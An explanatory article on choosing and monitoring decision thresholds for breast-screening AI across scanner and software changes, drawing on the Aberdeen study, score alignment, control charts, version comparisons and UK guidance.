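When Mia's result is compared with the first reader's, a lower threshold makes the two differ more often, so more women get a second human reading and more are recalled. When Mia is used as an extra reader, a lower threshold sends more women to the extra review. Only the extra-reader role affected patients during the study, and the researchers calculated the results of the other role afterwards.

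The percentages are consistent with a total of about 106 cancers, so neighbouring operating points differ by at most one cancer. The recall figures are a much firmer basis for choosing between them.

### Setting a local threshold

The Aberdeen study suggests a procedure that any hospital can follow:

1. **Collect local cases.** Take recent examinations from every combination of scanner model and software version, as recorded in the image headers. Women with cancer and healthy women should come from the same machines and the same period, because mismatched samples more than doubled false positives in some of the Swedish VAI-B tests.
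2. **Choose the target in advance.** It can be a sensitivity, a recall rate or a share of healthy women flagged, and it should suit the AI's task.
3. **Set a threshold for each scanner model and software version.** In St. Gallen, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that separate thresholds flagged far fewer women without losing cancers overall.
4. **Test the thresholds on other women.** A threshold always looks better on the cases used to choose it.
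5. **State the uncertainty.** Give confidence intervals for sensitivity and for the share of healthy women flagged. Record the AI version, scanner model, scanner software and date beside each threshold, because a change in any of the first three can invalidate it.

In Aberdeen, Kheiron calculated the thresholds and university researchers tested them on data that the company could not access. This division is sensible, but the hospital then depends on the company whenever a scanner changes. The researchers considered letting hospitals adjust thresholds themselves, but expected many to lack the data or expertise. They suggested a national framework with representative data instead.

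### Why a few dozen cancers are not enough

A threshold chosen to reach a given sensitivity depends on the few cancers with the lowest scores. Suppose a hospital has 35 cancers from a new scanner and wants a sensitivity of at least 90%. It can miss three, so it sets the threshold at the fourth-lowest cancer score. If one more cancer had happened to score low, the threshold would have been lower. With 35 cancers, the true sensitivity of a threshold chosen this way could be anywhere from about 77% to 97%.

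Such errors greatly affect recalls. In the invented programme of 10,000 women, thresholds with sensitivities of 80%, 90% and 95% had recall rates of 5.6%, 15.6% and 45.4% respectively.

After the upgrade, Aberdeen's new images included few cancers, so the researchers gave Kheiron 35 more from one upgraded machine to make the second threshold more reliable. That left only 31 of that machine's cancers for the test, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI's sensitivity on them ran from 66% to 95%.

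Setting a threshold to flag a chosen share of healthy women takes much less screening than setting it to reach a chosen sensitivity. To flag 10% of healthy women, the hospital sets the threshold at the score that the top tenth of them reach, which is the 200th-highest score among 2,000 women. By the formula for estimating a percentage, estimating a sensitivity near 90% to within five points takes 138 cancers. At Aberdeen's cancer rate, that means about 17,000 examinations, or 11 months of screening on all five machines. Estimating a flagged share near 10% to within two points takes about 860 healthy women, or two to three weeks of screening.

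*Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* reports running the risk model Mirai on 114,229 local mammograms and defining the highest-scoring tenth as high risk, because the clinic could handle that many women. The mammograms dated from 2006 to 2023. Scanners and software usually change over such a period, so the threshold may flag more or less than a tenth of today's women.

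Such a target does not guarantee how many cancers the AI will find. If the AI is worse at ranking women with cancer above healthy women on a new scanner, flagging the same 10% finds fewer cancers. A hospital can combine the two approaches by using the cancers from all its scanners to decide what share of healthy women to flag, then setting each scanner's threshold to flag that share. It should still check sensitivity on each scanner as cancers accumulate.

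### Aligning scores without diagnoses

Unsupervised prediction alignment, a rank-matching method from Roschewitz and colleagues, automates this idea by adjusting the scores instead of the threshold. It fits a curve that converts each score *s* from the new scanner into the reference score *t* for which *F*(*t*) = *G*(*s*), where *F*(*t*) is the share of examinations scoring at or below *t* on the reference scanner and *G*(*s*) is the share scoring at or below *s* on the new one. Unlike a new threshold, alignment gives a score the same meaning on every scanner, which helps radiologists who see the scores. In one comparison, alignment reduced the calibration error on the new scanner from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the reference scanner's 0.13.

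The researchers also simulated a software upgrade by sharpening the images from one scanner. They assumed 250 examinations a week and refitted the curve every week on the previous two weeks. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed sharply at the upgrade but recovered quickly. With a two-week window, however, the curve is fitted only to old images in the first week after an upgrade, and half the images are still old in the second. A hospital that knows the date of an upgrade should therefore not rely on the AI's flags until it has refitted the curve on new images only.

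The lead researchers worked for Kheiron, but the model was a simple network trained for the study, not Mia. The evidence supports the principle but does not show how well alignment would have worked in Aberdeen.

Alignment assumes that only the images have changed. If cancer is more common among the new women, alignment makes the classifier miss many more cancers. In the hypothetical clinic where 2,000 of 10,000 women have cancer, the old threshold flags 20% of the women and finds 80% of the cancers. Alignment would bring the flagged share back down to 5.6%, or 560 women. Even if all of them had cancer, the classifier would find only 28% of the cancers.

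The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a mobile unit moves to a district where women are older, or have denser breasts and a higher risk. Their scores rise because their risk is higher, and alignment cancels the rise. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend choosing reference examinations with the same cancer frequency as the new site, if that frequency is known. If the cause of a shift is unknown, they advise against automatic correction and suggest waiting a few days so that a person can look for other causes.

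Score alignment cannot correct a lower AUC, and it can hide problems. Aligned scores always have nearly the same distribution, so the share of women flagged stays steady even when the images have changed badly. Monitoring must therefore use the original scores.

### Monitoring week by week

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, tells users to expect a fixed AI model's performance to decline as scanners, software and patients change.

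Each week, a hospital can record the following for every scanner:

- the software version in the image headers
- the number of examinations and how many the AI could not read
- the median AI score and the share of women flagged
- the women's age and breast density
- how often the AI and the radiologists disagreed.

None of this requires a diagnosis. The age and density figures help show whether the women or the images have changed.

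A control chart shows whether a weekly figure has moved by more than chance allows. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025) describes the approach, which comes from factory quality control. Suppose a scanner handles 250 women a week and the AI normally flags 10% of them. The standard deviation of the weekly share is

√(0.10 · 0.90 / 250) = 1.9 percentage points.

The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the average, or 4.3% and 15.7%. By chance alone, the weekly share would fall outside them about once in 370 weeks on one scanner, or once in 74 weeks somewhere among five. If an upgrade like Aberdeen's raised the share to 24%, the share would almost certainly cross the upper limit in the first week. Aberdeen's machines averaged only about 70 women a week, and at that volume the upper limit is near 21%. A share of 24% would then exceed it in about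 three weeks out of four.

This chart is slow to detect small changes. If the true share rose from 10% to 13%, a week would cross the limit only about one time in ten. A cumulative sum chart reacts faster because it adds up small deviations. Sahiner (2024), of the US Food and Drug Administration, tested such charts for mammography software with simulations and with a change produced by filtering the images. For the 250-women scanner, a suitable rule is

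new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + this week's share − 10 − 1.5),

with an alarm when the sum exceeds 6. The 1.5 is half of the three-point rise that the hospital wants to detect, and it stops ordinary variation from accumulating.

| Week | Women flagged | Share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 10.4% | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | 9.2% | 0 |
| 3 | 32 | 12.8% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 34 | 13.6% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 31 | 12.4% | 4.3 |
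| 6 | 36 | 14.4% | 7.2 (alarm) |

No single week exceeded 15.7%, but the sum raised an alarm in week 6. On average, this rule detects a rise to 13% in about five weeks, while the simple limits take about ten and have a similar rate of false alarms. The hospital also needs a matching sum to detect falls in the recall rate, which are more dangerous because they mean missed cancers and nobody complains about too few recalls.

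After an alarm, the hospital first checks the image header for a new software version, then the mix of women examined, then the image quality. It should run the same checks after every planned upgrade, even without an alarm.

Score charts cannot show whether the AI still finds cancers, so the hospital also has to audit interval cancers once the screening interval has passed. For each interval cancer, it looks up the original AI score, then sorts the cases by scanner, scanner software and AI version. As in Aberdeen, radiologists can also review whether the cancer was visible on the screening mammogram. The hospital has to store the scores and version numbers at the time of screening, because the old AI version may no longer be available when the audit takes place.

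An audit of one machine is imprecise. At Aberdeen's rate of about 2.8 recorded interval cancers per 1,000 examinations, a machine would have roughly ten a year, and chance alone could make that four or sixteen. Auditors therefore need to pool results from machines with the same model and software, across hospitals if possible.

### When the AI itself changes

A new version of the AI can shift scores just as a scanner upgrade does. The Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) ran two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 examinations, all from Siemens machines. Version 2.1 ranked women with cancer better overall, but it ranked some of them worse than the other version did.

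| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations scoring 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers scoring 10 | 642 of 737 | 689 of 737 |
| Interval cancers scoring 10 | 90 of 200 | 89 of 200 |
| Radiologists' false positives scoring 10 | 774 of 3,071 | 963 of 3,071 |
| Screen-detected cancers scoring 1–7 | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers scoring 1–7 | 61 | 67 |

The update moved 58 screen-detected cancers up to the top score of 10 and 11 down from it. Among interval cancers, 23 moved up and 24 moved down, so the total hardly changed. In a programme where two radiologists read the examinations that score 10 and one reads the rest, the 11 downgraded cancers would have had one reader instead of two. The new version also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, so it could reinforce some of those false alarms.

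The share of examinations at each score changed as well. Riveira-Martin and colleagues explain that Transpara's developer calibrates the scale to put about the same number of examinations at each score. On the Norwegian images, version 1.7 put between 5.0% and 12.2% of examinations at each score, and version 2.1 put between 9.0% and 11.1%. The update brought the scores closer to an even spread, but in a programme that treated scores of 1 and 2 as safe, it would have increased that group from 17.2% to 18.1% of examinations. The study used one vendor's machines, so the shifts could differ on others.

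A British study used a faster test, running two versions of Lunit's INSIGHT MMG on 600 difficult cases from PERFORMS, the scheme that tests the NHS's own mammogram readers. The outcomes were already known, and more than 1,200 people had read the cases between 2012 and 2023. The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, not a significant difference. Specificity was 87.4% for the old version and 88.2% for the new one, against 79.0% for the human readers. The new version's sensitivity was 88.7%, against 83.2% for the humans.

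A fixed test set like this can show within days that an update has not made the AI much worse. Hospitals cannot use it to set a threshold, because it has more cancers and harder cases than routine screening, and it may not include images made with a hospital's current scanner software. With 600 cases, it could also miss a small drop in performance. Before switching, a hospital should therefore run the old and new versions on its own recent examinations, compare the share of healthy women each one flags, and list the cancers that only one version finds.

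Developers can update their software often. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) describes a product whose developer installed new versions in the ninth and fifteenth months of live monitoring, each adding new types of finding. The team repeated its calibration test after each update, and accuracy improved slightly.

### What British rules require

British law makes the manufacturer responsible for monitoring its product throughout its life, in proportion to the risk. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists sets out this duty and the hospital's own. Since October 2024, regulations on medical radiation have required every provider to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-ray images. The inventory must list the company, the brand name, the current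 version, the year the software was first installed and the year the current version was installed. It need not include the decision threshold or the scanner's software version, so hospitals should add both.

The rest of the document is professional guidance, not law. It advises each department to name a person responsible for monitoring, to compare the AI's performance across scanners and image-processing software, and to watch especially closely after any change to the AI or the scanner. It also lists questions for suppliers, including whether they revalidate performance after updates and whenever a hospital introduces new scanners. Staff should report incidents that harmed or nearly harmed a patient to the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA.

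The guidance leaves sample sizes, alarm limits and audit intervals to local committees. It uses Aberdeen as a case study. Researchers found the jump in recalls there in past data, although the guidance says staff noticed it during clinical use. The case is therefore a better argument for testing before an upgrade than for relying on staff to notice problems afterwards. In the second case study, an update to software that measures lung nodules on CT scans changed the number of nodules found in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured size differed enough to change their care.

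Screening programmes can set stricter conditions than the general rules do. The *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021) favoured software that is updated occasionally, with each update evaluated before use, over software that keeps learning. The government has since withdrawn the guidance and replaced it with a position statement by the UK National Screening Committee.

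Two radiologists still read each mammogram in routine NHS screening. In November 2026 England began EDITH, a trial of AI support that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, 张 (2026) reports for Xinhua that at least one radiologist will read every examination at the trial's 30 sites. The NHS will change its procedure only if the trial shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as current practice.
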